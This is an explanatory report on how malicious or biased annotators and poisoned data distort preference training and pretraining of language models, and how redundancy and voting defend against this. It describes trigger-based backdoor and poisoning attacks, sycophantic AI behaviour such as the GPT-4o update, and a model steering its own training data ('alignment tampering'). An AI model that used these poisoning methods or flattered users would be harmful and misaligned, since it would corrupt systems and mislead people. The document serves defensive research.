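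Insecure code was the exception. With 200 poisoned examples in 2,000, the model wrote code with the attacker's security flaw in 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a model's existing tendency is easier than replacing what it knows with a new claim. The code result is the most worrying for users because it doesn't depend on a multiple-choice test and the flaw is easy to overlook.

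The training method also mattered. With DPO in place of KTO, the same attack produced the false claim in 11% of multiple-choice tests and 5% of open answers. The paper calls these effects "comparable" to those under KTO, but 11% is far below 51% or 65%. In Sanderson's experiments, by contrast, DPO was the more vulnerable method, though they compared it with RLHF rather than KTO and gave the attacker control of a trigger.

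Hillel and colleagues did not attack a commercial system. They used GPT-5 only to check that a strong model would respond to their prompts as intended, and they acknowledge that companies may have safeguards they could not evaluate. In their main tests, poisoned votes made up 10% of all the feedback. One person can cast 200 votes in an afternoon, but a 10% share on a service that collects a million ratings would require 100,000. A single user therefore poses little threat to large services if the effect depends on the share of poisoned votes, but a serious one if 200 votes are enough however many other people vote.

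### Does the share or the number matter?

Researchers disagree about how much a few malicious annotators can change. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 models trained with DPO. The attacker could rewrite preferred answers to mention a chosen brand or political topic whenever a trigger was present. The experiment poisoned 3% of the data, following *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner and colleagues' earlier study of false preference data in RLHF. On average across four such topics, the attack raised the rate of mentions by less than one percentage point in the most resistant model and by 82 points in the most vulnerable. Larger models were not reliably safer.

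When Fu and colleagues varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5%, the effect grew steadily. But they did this within one dataset, so the number of false examples rose with the share, and either could explain the result. A version of DPO designed for noisy labels gave almost no protection. Such methods are designed to handle random errors, not an attacker's systematic ones. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions meant to withstand a limited number of deliberately reversed labels as well as random errors.

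The strongest evidence that the number of malicious examples matters comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, adding documents designed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger. At every model size, 250 of these documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

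The number of poisoned examples also determined the outcome when Souly and colleagues later fine-tuned finished models by training them further on example answers. But their attacker wrote whole documents or answers, and the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. An annotator who casts 250 votes only chooses between texts that other people or models wrote, so these results don't show that 250 false votes can corrupt any chatbot.

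Hillel and colleagues offer more direct evidence about votes. In their test with financial news, adding 100 poisoned examples to 10,000 clean ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false headline from 34% to 73%. They argue that ordinary feedback does little to cancel the attacker's because it is about other things. This was again a multiple-choice test on a small model.

Other work suggests that what matters is the share of the data that is poisoned, not the number of poisoned examples. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning data to give a model a general liking for a chosen subject, and found that 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) cite a mathematical result by Nika and others that an attacker who misleads RLHF by adding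 false comparisons must add them in proportion to the size of the dataset.

Yang and colleagues themselves studied attackers who reverse existing choices, using a simplified form of DPO. They proved that the number of reversals needed to reach the attacker's target exactly is at least

$$\frac{\lVert g \rVert}{2\beta}$$

where $\lVert g \rVert$ measures how strongly training on the honest data would pull a model away from the attacker's target. The setting β plays the same part as the penalty weight in the earlier example about flattery. A smaller β makes each reversal weaker, so the attacker needs more of them.

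The formula suggests how both sides could be right. Suppose the attacker wants the model to give longer answers in general. Every honest comparison in which a shorter answer won pulls against this, so doubling the honest data roughly doubles the pull and the number of reversals required. The attack's success then depends on the share of comparisons that are reversed. If the attacker instead wants a change that appears only after a trigger, more honest comparisons add almost nothing to the pull because they don't contain the trigger, and a fixed number of false examples may be enough.

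This explanation fits most of the results. The number of documents mattered in Souly's attack, which used a trigger, while the share mattered in that test of Draganov's attack, which had none. A narrow subject may act much like a trigger because few honest users will have rated answers about it, as with the headlines in the financial news test. The relevant share would then be the share of judgements on that subject, as in the earlier vaccine example.

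Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on 5,000 examples designed to make it answer in German whenever a particular name appeared. These examples had no effect on their own, but when the researchers added 100,000 similar examples without the name, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared. The clean examples probably helped by showing the same kind of task without the name, which allowed the model to link the German to the name rather than to the task. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. It also used fine-tuning data, so it is unknown whether honest votes could strengthen false ones in the same way.

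General damage seems to follow the share of corrupt data more closely. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that when part of a model's pretraining data is corrupt, the loss of quality in its predictions of clean text grows as a power of the corrupt share. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), planted online comments made models favour one of two named alternatives. In the smallest model, the preference rose by 3 percentage points when the comments made up 0.001% of the text and by 18.6 points at 0.1%. Later training on example answers removed more than half of the effect in that model and over 85% in the largest ones.

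For RLHF with a reward model, it is still unclear whether the share or the number of false comparisons matters more. Rando and Tramèr found that poisoning 3% of the data and going through it twice worked less well than poisoning 5% and going through it once, although the chatbot was trained on more triggered prompts in the first case. They took this as a sign that the share matters more, even though their attack used a trigger. But repeating a false comparison is not the same as adding a different one, and the reward model had learned from fewer false comparisons in the 3% case. A better test would keep the number of false comparisons fixed at, say, 2,000, and repeat the whole process with 40,000, 400,000 and 4 million honest ones.

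## How do biased or poorly trained annotators distort a system without meaning to?

In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, an attacker had to falsify about 5% of the comparisons to corrupt a chatbot. A mistake that most honest annotators share can affect much more of the data. Annotators may misread language they don't know well, favour answers that please them, or pick a good answer that also contains something unwanted.

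### Dialect and offensive language

Programs that detect abusive posts learn from posts that people have labelled. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. The smaller collection had 25,000 tweets, each labelled by at least three workers as hate speech, offensive or neither. The larger had 100,000, each labelled by five workers as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

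The researchers estimated each tweet's dialect from its wording. Tweets that looked like African American English were much more likely to be labeled "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the larger one (0.35). The workers may have been right about some of these tweets. The smaller collection came from searching Twitter for terms from a database of hate speech, so it wasn't a representative sample of anyone's writing.

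Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and counted its false alarms, the tweets it flagged but the workers had not.

| Training data | Label wrongly given | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 100,000 tweets | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The workers had not given these tweets the labels that the classifiers did, so the classifiers had exaggerated the pattern in the workers' labels. An ordinary accuracy test would have hidden the problem. The classifier trained on the smaller collection was right about 94.3% of the tweets in African American English but only 87.5% of the white-aligned ones. These figures are compatible only if the workers had called at least seven in eight of the African American English tweets offensive. When that many tweets carry the label, a classifier that overuses it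 still scores well.

The same classifier also gave new tweets in African American English an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, against 18.5% for those in white-aligned English. Among users who had reported their own race, the figures were 20.0% for tweets by African American authors and 13.5% for those by white authors. This gap is smaller, but it doesn't depend on guessing anyone's dialect. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on five sets of tweets.

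To find out whether the workers lacked information, Sap and colleagues had new workers judge 1,351 tweets, with five judgements of each tweet in each of three groups. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw its likely dialect, and a third received a prompt to consider the author's likely race. These are the shares of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English:

| Information given | Could offend someone | Offends me |
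|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the reductions were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. Some of the original labels therefore probably came from unfamiliarity, which a line of context can partly correct. But the workers may also have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, and the experiment had no independent standard of which tweets were offensive. The researchers did not train a classifier on the new labels to see whether it would produce fewer false alarms.

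Annotators' prejudices can also affect their ratings. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) compared annotators' ratings with their beliefs. According to a review of this research, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Scores for anti-Black language from Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector made by Google's sister company Jigsaw, matched these annotators' ratings better than other people's.

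*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that even with perfect labels, a model may learn a false link between a dialect and abuse if the dialect happens to be more common among the abusive examples it is trained on.

Newer systems have a related weakness. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, used rules to translate 1,843 items from RewardBench into African American English and tested 17 reward models on both versions. Every model was less accurate on the translated version, by about 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model correctly preferred a refusal when the user asked "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred the answer that revealed the PIN when the user asked "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

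Mire and colleagues also found that all 17 models gave higher scores to the standard English version of an answer than to its translation into African American English. On pairs of texts written by people, however, nine models significantly favoured the African American English version and six the standard one. The models may therefore have been reacting partly to awkward translations. The study didn't trace the bias to particular annotators, and a reward model could have acquired it from text it was trained on before any human judgements.

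### Answers that please

A natural explanation for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is that annotators reward it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested this on 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to make its models more helpful. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive they were, and estimated how much each feature affected the annotator's choice.

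Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer annotators preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Annotators also rewarded truthfulness. In a separate test, people usually preferred an answer that corrected a user's mistake, but they sometimes chose a well-written answer that confirmed it.

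Agreement is often the right response, though, because users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore also judged whether the user's claim was valid. They used an AI grader that matched human labels about 92% of the time in validation tests. They applied it to three sets of human preference data, took the share of comparisons in which the winning answer was more agreeable than the losing one, and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable.

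| Dataset | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | −2.3% |

Annotators' overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it concerns valid claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter. However, on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models, people clearly favoured answers that endorsed a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim. Annotators for Community Alignment, who came from five countries, slightly preferred the opposite.

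The difference may come from who writes the question. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) suggests that the bias should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, because that person may share the mistake in the prompt. Chatbot Arena fits this, but the datasets also differ in their questions, instructions and annotators, so the comparison does not properly test the idea.

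Human feedback is only one source of sycophancy. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. The experiment involved no training, so annotators could not have caused the increase.

Annotators also respond to how an answer looks. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a popular collection of training data for reward models. When only one of the two answers was formatted as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When the researchers rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, models preferred the list version in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier version in 60.1%.

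People who judged the rewritten pairs liked lists about as much as the reward models did, probably because formatting stands out when little else differs. The rise from 65.5% to 89.5% therefore does not by itself show amplification. Length is a better example of divergence, as models and people often disagreed about the wordier answers. Mire and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Zhou and others that found a bias in preference data against answers expressing uncertainty.

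### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, a preference for pleasing answers contributed to a failure in ChatGPT, which some 500 million people used each week. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models used in ChatGPT, on 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

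OpenAI published two explanations of the update. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". It mentions thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the signals OpenAI uses to teach its models, but does not specify what had changed. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), describes the parts of the update more precisely.

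| Part of the update | Role that OpenAI gave it |
|---|---|
| An additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Such feedback can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift |
| Better use of memory about the user | Makes sycophancy worse in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |
| Fresher data | May have contributed; OpenAI gave no mechanism |
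| All the changes together | Weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check |

OpenAI therefore did not attribute the model's sycophancy to thumbs ratings alone. It called its explanation an early assessment, and neither post describes a test in which engineers removed one change at a time.

The combination could explain why each change looked beneficial by itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores a plain answer 1 point above a flattering one, and that each of three changes gives the flattering answer an extra 0.4. The plain answer still wins with one or two of the changes, but with all three the flattering answer wins by 0.2.

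OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem partly because they relied on similar feedback, which favours a flattering model if people approve of flattery. The company had tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, preferences and usage. Other tests of its behaviour also had good results, but none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response.

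### How training strengthens a slight preference

The earlier calculation of how optimisation amplifies a slight taste for flattery can be repeated with real preference data. In the Chatbot Arena sample, the winning answer was more agreeable than its rival in 28.4% of comparisons and less agreeable in 19.8%. The rest were ties. By the Bradley–Terry formula, ignoring the ties, this corresponds to a score difference of

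$$\ln\frac{28.4}{19.8} \approx 0.36$$

in favour of agreement. The Community Alignment figures, 15.8% and 14.3%, give a difference of only 0.10. If the penalty weight β is 0.1, as before, full optimisation multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by $e^{3.6}$, or about 37, in the first case and by $e^{1.0}$, or about 2.7, in the second.

| Agreeable answers before training | After training, Chatbot Arena | After training, Community Alignment |
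|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 73% |
| 10% | 80% | 23% |
| 1% | 27% | 3% |

These figures exaggerate the effect in practice, because they are based on the assumptions that only agreement affects the score and that training continues until the score can't improve further. But they do show why the size of the preference in the data is a poor guide to the size of the effect. The effect also depends on how the chatbot behaves before this training, since there is little to strengthen if it hardly ever endorses mistakes.

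A real reward model also gives credit for accuracy, which can outweigh the preference for agreement. Shapira and colleagues worked out when it does. What counts is whether the reward model gives higher scores to answers that endorse a user's false belief than to answers that correct it. If it does, optimisation makes the chatbot more sycophantic, and if it doesn't, optimisation makes it less so. (This holds for gentle optimisation; under strong optimisation, a few unusually high-scoring answers can reverse the direction.)

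The formula gives much more weight to clear preferences, so counting how often each kind of answer wins is not enough to settle this. If annotators pick the endorsing answer 55% of the time in one pair, the balance moves 0.2 towards endorsement, but if 95% of them reject it in another pair, the balance moves 2.9 the other way. One clear rejection can therefore outweigh 14 slight preferences, so annotators who firmly reject the worst flattery could protect a model from their own mild liking for the rest.

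Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score answers that endorse a user's mistake above answers that correct it. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and generated 64 answers of each kind for every question. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the prompts where endorsing answers had scored higher, and more truthful on the rest.

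### Good answers with an unwanted trait

Annotators can strengthen a trait that they don't like at all, provided it tends to appear in the better answer. Suppose a reward model's score has two parts, $w_q$ points for being helpful and $w_t$ points for mentioning a certain brand. If every helpful answer in the data mentions the brand and no unhelpful one does, the difference in score between the two answers is always

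$$w_q + w_t$$

If annotators choose the helpful answer 73% of the time, and only that answer mentions the brand, the points the reward model gives for helpfulness and for the brand must add up to 1. The data fit equally well whether the model gives the whole point to helpfulness, gives it to the brand, or splits it between them. An annotator who could explain the choice would say that the brand was irrelevant, but a comparison records only which answer was chosen. To separate the two effects, the reward model needs pairs in which the helpful answer doesn't mention the brand or both answers do.

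Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a model that exploits this. When a prompt contained "can you", their 7-billion-parameter model tended to give either a helpful, safe answer that kept mentioning "AI" or a poor, often harmful answer that didn't. They call the result alignment tampering because the model being trained supplies the answers that people compare, and so influences its own training data.

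GPT-4.1 served as the annotator and ranked answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41.2% of the resulting pairs, the winner mentioned "AI" and the loser did not; the opposite happened in 0.12%. As a check, 20 people judged answers to 1,000 prompts and produced a similar imbalance, 36.1% to 1.3%. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, so it was not favoring the word itself.

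The reward model trained on these choices learned to favour answers containing the word "AI". On new pairs with similar content, it scored the answer with "AI" higher 76.9% of the time. After the optimisation step, 100% of the chatbot's answers contained the word, up from 19.4%.

This model was an extreme case because its designers had deliberately made the answers without "AI" bad. In a milder version, where answers with the word were only slightly better, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised the share containing "AI" from 11.0% to 33.2%. When answers with and without the word were about equally good, the share did not rise.

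Hahm and colleagues also used the distorted comparisons to train two ordinary models that had no link between the word and quality. The word became more common in their answers too, but only from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. Most of the effect in the main experiment therefore seems to have depended on the chatbot's good answers already containing the unwanted trait.

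Repeating the whole process eventually helped. By the fifth round, the chatbot mentioned "AI" so often that both answers in many new pairs contained it, so those comparisons no longer rewarded the word. But the answers also improved more slowly in that round. Two reward models designed to resist such errors limited the word to 59% and 67% of answers, but also lost much of the gain in quality.

The researchers leave open whether alignment tampering happens without anyone engineering it, but milder confusion of the same kind probably does. In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied, when only one answer contained technical jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time, perhaps because knowledgeable answers tend to use technical terms. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added jargon to an answer and changed little else, reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than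 half the cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe a similar risk with agreement. If most users in a dataset are right, annotators will correctly reward answers that agree with them, and the model may learn that agreeing is good in general.

A developer can look for such traits before training. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that finds the features behind annotators' choices without anyone having to guess them in advance. Across seven datasets, a small number of understandable features accounted for most of the preferences. Finding a feature gives the developer something specific to check, though it doesn't show whether annotators wanted it.

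### Why these errors are harder to spot than sabotage

An annotator with a common bias does not stand out from their colleagues, whereas a saboteur does, at least on the items they falsify. If people have no preference between a flattering answer and an equally accurate plain one, two of them will agree on such a pair half the time. If each picks the flattering answer 70% of the time, they will agree in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases. The shared bias makes them look more reliable, and an annotator who resists flattery looks like the outlier.

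Temporary conditions could have the same effect as lasting attitudes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful work, such as long exposure to distressing material, may change what annotators prefer. Annotators who work under the same conditions might then shift in the same direction, and averaging their answers would not remove the shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way to test this hypothesis but report no measurements of annotators.

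Honest annotators with a shared bias can affect every item the bias applies to, because they have no reason to hold back. Malicious annotators can do some things that honest ones almost never would, such as planting a secret trigger, but they have to keep their false answers few enough to avoid suspicion. Each choice a biased annotator makes may also be defensible. Someone who prefers the friendlier of two accurate answers, for example, has made no mistake that a reviewer could point to.

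Testing annotators on items with known answers helps only if the person who wrote those answers doesn't share the bias. If that person also mistakes African American English for abuse, annotators who understand the dialect will fail the test.

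## Why ask several people about the same item, and how many are enough?

Redundancy means collecting several independent judgements of the same item. It helps because annotators who err independently can correct one another, though annotators who share a bias repeat the same mistakes. The simplest way to combine the judgements into one label is a majority vote, which removes many random errors and stops some attacks. However, each extra judgement of an old item uses money that could have been spent on labelling a new one.

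### How a majority vote removes random errors

Suppose three annotators compare the same two answers, one of which is better, and each independently picks the better one 80% of the time. All three are right in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of cases. Exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 38.4% of cases, where the 3 is there because any of the three could be the one who errs. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, and the error rate falls from 20% for a single annotator to 10.4%.

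Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the general formula. If 2N + 1 annotators are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

$$q = \sum_{i=0}^{N} \binom{2N+1}{i}\, p^{\,2N+1-i}(1-p)^{i}$$

Here i is the number of wrong votes, and the term in brackets counts the ways to choose who cast them. An odd number of annotators rules out ties.

| Accuracy of each annotator | Majority of three | Majority of five | Majority of seven |
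|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 42.5% | 40.7% | 39.2% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 71.0% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 87.4% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 96.7% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.7% |

Each extra pair of annotators improves accuracy less than the pair before. A panel can be much smaller if its members are more accurate. It needs 13 people to reach 99% accuracy if each is right 80% of the time, but only five if each is right 90% of the time.

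The underlying result is Condorcet's jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes a choice between two options, one of them correct, and voters who judge independently and have the same probability of being right. If that probability is above one half, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% as voters are added. Adding voters makes the majority less accurate when the probability is below one half, as in the top row of the table.

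Few annotators are wrong more often than right overall, but they may be mostly wrong on one kind of item. Laypeople labelling medical scans, for example, could label most scans correctly and still usually miss a rare condition. On scans showing that condition, a majority vote of three laypeople would be wrong more often than one layperson. Real annotators also break the assumption that their errors are independent, since an item that misleads one person often misleads others.

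Annotators also differ in skill. If three annotators are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, their majority is right 90.2% of the time, barely better than the best annotator alone. With accuracies of 65%, 80% and 95%, the majority is right only 91.0% of the time, and the company would do better to use only the best annotator, if it knew who that was. Weighted votes are an attempt to use these differences.

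### What hostile annotators can do to a vote

Now suppose that 5% of a large workforce is hostile, that the company assigns three people to each item at random, and that honest annotators never err. With one annotator per item, hostile annotators decide 5% of the items. With three, they need at least two of the votes, which happens with probability

$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 = 0.00725$$

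or on about 0.7% of items. A single hostile vote achieves nothing, and two hostile people seldom meet on the same item. To win the 5% of comparisons that Rando and Tramèr needed to corrupt a chatbot, hostile annotators would have to make up about 13.5% of a workforce that judges in panels of three.

Random assignment is essential because hostile annotators who can choose their own work can choose the same items. Suppose a workforce of 40, the size of InstructGPT's, has two hostile members, and everyone does an equal share of the work. With one judgement per item, the two control 5% of the items. With three, each of them judges 7.5% of the items. If they pick the same ones, they outvote the third person every time, so the extra judgements raise their control from 5% to 7.5%.

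The 0.7% figure also depends on honest annotators never erring. If they are right 80% of the time and hostile ones are always wrong, a randomly chosen judgement is right with probability 0.8 × (1 − h), where h is the hostile share. With 5% hostile, that is 76%, and a majority of three is right 85.5% of the time, compared with 89.6% if no annotators were hostile. Hostile annotators therefore lower accuracy by about four percentage points, the same as with one judgement per item. Voting still raises overall accuracy, but it no longer reduces the damage they do, because one hostile vote and one honest mistake are enough to make the majority wrong.

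Voting stops helping altogether when a random judgement is right only half the time:

$$0.8\,(1-h) = 0.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad h = 1 - \frac{0.5}{0.8} = 37.5\%$$

Beyond this limit, larger panels do worse than single annotators. The limit is lower when honest annotators are less accurate, and is 16.7% if they are right only 60% of the time.

This is a worst case because it requires saboteurs to know the right answer even where honest annotators don't. If saboteurs judge no better than honest annotators and reverse every choice, they will be right by accident 20% of the time. Voting then helps as long as fewer than half the annotators are saboteurs.

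### When the attacker also writes the prompt

This protection is missing when one person writes a prompt and is the only judge of the answers. The simulated attacker in Rando and Tramèr's experiment relied on this to plant a trigger. As a precaution, they suggest that one annotator choose the prompt and another rank the answers. They report that Anthropic's researchers had not explored this because a single annotator was giving them good results.

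The suggestion would make a large difference. Suppose annotators write 10,000 prompts, 5% of the writers are hostile, and each hostile writer adds the trigger to every prompt they write. The trigger then appears in 500 prompts. If honest judges never err, the number of false choices among those 500 depends on who judges them.

| Judge of the 500 prompts | False choices |
|---|---|
| The writer | 500 |
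| One other annotator, chosen at random | 25 |
| A majority of three others, chosen at random | About 4 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first change, which requires no extra judgements. The honest judges also counteract the attack, because each time one of them picks the safe answer to a prompt containing the trigger, the reward model receives evidence that the trigger makes no difference. Even if honest judges err 20% of the time, one independent judge per prompt gives 380 correct choices and 120 false ones.

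When the writer and the judge are different people, the judge must guess what the writer wanted. But separating them may also reduce sycophancy if people mostly reward agreement with their own mistakes, as Shapira and colleagues suggest.

Even when different people write the prompts and judge the answers, a hostile prompt writer keeps some influence by choosing which subjects the model learns about. This separation is also impractical for users' feedback, since usually only the person who asked the question sees the answer.

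### Three judgements of one item, or one judgement each of three?

A company that can pay for 12,000 judgements can label 12,000 items once each or 4,000 items three times each. The second option gives more accurate labels but only a third as many training examples.

Sheng and colleagues found that collecting more labels for the same items is sometimes better than labelling new ones, and sometimes worse. They took datasets with known labels, reversed some labels at random to imitate annotators' mistakes, and trained decision trees, a simple kind of classifier. On a dataset about mushrooms, when annotators were right only 60% of the time, collecting more labels for 100 mushrooms was better than labelling new ones. When they were right 80% of the time, labelling new mushrooms was better than collecting more labels for an initial 50. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022)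 added controlled errors to a collection of handwritten digits and likewise found that repeated labels matter more as errors become more common.

The answer also depends on the cost of obtaining each item. In another of Sheng's experiments, an item cost three times as much as a label, so an item with five labels cost only twice as much as an item with one (8 units instead of 4). At 60% accuracy, five labels per item did better than one on 11 of 12 datasets and tied on the other.

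Asking several people is less worthwhile when the task is to compare chatbot answers. A computer can generate the answers easily, so most of the work is in reading them, and every new judge has to do that again.

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) made a stronger case for single labels in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*. They proved that, with two possible labels and a large enough budget, labeling each item once is best if annotators are right at least 82.5% of the time. The proof applies to their own training method, which estimates each annotator's reliability by comparing their labels with the model's predictions, then retrains the model using those estimates.

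The researchers tested Khetan's method on 50,000 pictures with simulated annotators, about a fifth of whom were always right while the rest guessed. Even with so many guessing, the method worked best with one label per picture. But a standard method that judges annotators by their disagreements with one another gave better results as the number of labels per picture rose from one to five. Khetan's method also worked best with single labels on photographs labelled by real crowdworkers.

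Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) ran the most direct test on language in *Clean or Annotate*. They used datasets with several human labels per item, so the errors were real human errors, and allowed 12,000 annotations for each of four tasks. They also tried a compromise in which they labelled 10,000 items once, trained a model, found the 1,000 labels that fit the model worst, and collected two more judgements for each. The scores are averages over models of different sizes.

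| Task | 12,000 items, one label each | 4,000 items, three labels each | 10,000 items, 1,000 of them rechecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting offensive language | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 |
| Judging the sentiment of a review | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 |
| Answering questions about news articles | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 |

Labelling everything three times gave the worst result for every task and every model. The compromise beat single labels by so little that some of the difference could be chance, especially in question answering, where scores varied by about 4.5 points between training runs. But rechecking the suspicious items worked better on all four tasks than rechecking 1,000 items chosen at random, so choosing the right items does seem to help. Lin, Mausam and Weld also found that single labels often train better classifiers,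 though this depends on the classifier, the annotators' accuracy and the budget.

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, reached a similar conclusion about labels used to test which of two finished classifiers is more accurate. Label errors shrink the better classifier's expected lead to 2q − 1 times its true size, where q is the accuracy of the labels. If annotators are right 80% of the time, this factor is 0.6 with one judgement per item and 0.79 with a majority vote of three, so voting makes the lead about 1.32 times as large. Spending the same money on single judgements of three times as many items makes the lead stand out from random variation √3, or about 1.73, times as clearly. The gain from a vote of three never exceeds 1.5, even with very poor annotators, so labelling more items is always the better use of the money in this calculation.

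The full proof covers large budgets, and a computer search through nearly five billion combinations of smaller numbers found no exception. The proof assumes that annotators are right more often than not on every item and that their errors do not systematically favour the worse classifier.

### Why these results do not settle the case for sabotage

Collecting one label per item works well against random errors because the model averages across similar items, so correct labels outweigh an occasional wrong one. If three people label three different photographs of cats instead of the same one, the model still gets three labels about cats, and it also learns from more examples. One label per item also works against a saboteur who reverses his choices on every subject, because his errors look much like careless ones and honest labels on similar items outweigh them.

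This averaging does not remove a backdoor, because honest comparisons on prompts without the trigger do not contradict the false comparisons on prompts with it. In the example above, judging another 10,000 ordinary prompts would not help, but getting a second opinion on the 500 prompts with the trigger would.

The experiments in favour of single labels would not have revealed such an attack. Chen and colleagues measured overall accuracy, which a backdoor barely changes. Khetan's method identifies annotators who disagree with the model, but a saboteur who labels honestly except when the trigger appears would rarely do so. Once the model has learned the backdoor, its predictions would match his false labels too.

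Dorner and Hardt's theorem can also fail if hostile annotators know which classifier they want to win. Suppose the better of two classifiers is right on 55% of the items where they differ, honest annotators never err, and 10% of annotators always side with the worse classifier. With one judgement per item, the better classifier wins only 0.55 × 0.9 = 49.5% of those items and loses the comparison. Adding more items makes the wrong result more certain. With three judgements per item, hostile annotators overturn only 2.8% of the correct labels, and the better classifier wins 53.5% of the items. Dorner and Hardt acknowledge that combining several labels can reverse the outcome when errors favour the worse classifier.

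One judgement per item is therefore often the best protection against random error, but a second independent judgement is most useful where an attacker has the most control, such as on prompts that annotators wrote themselves.

### Asking again only where it matters

Asking for a fixed number of judgements per item is wasteful even when repetition is worthwhile. If the first two of three annotators agree, the third can't change the result, so a company that asks for a third judgement only when the first two differ gets the same labels as one that always asks for three. With annotators who are right 80% of the time, the first two differ on 32% of items, so the average is 2.32 judgements per item, 23% fewer than three.

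Split votes also deserve more attention than unanimous ones. If two answers are equally likely to be the better one before anyone votes, and three annotators are each 80% accurate, a unanimous vote is right 98.5% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single annotator.

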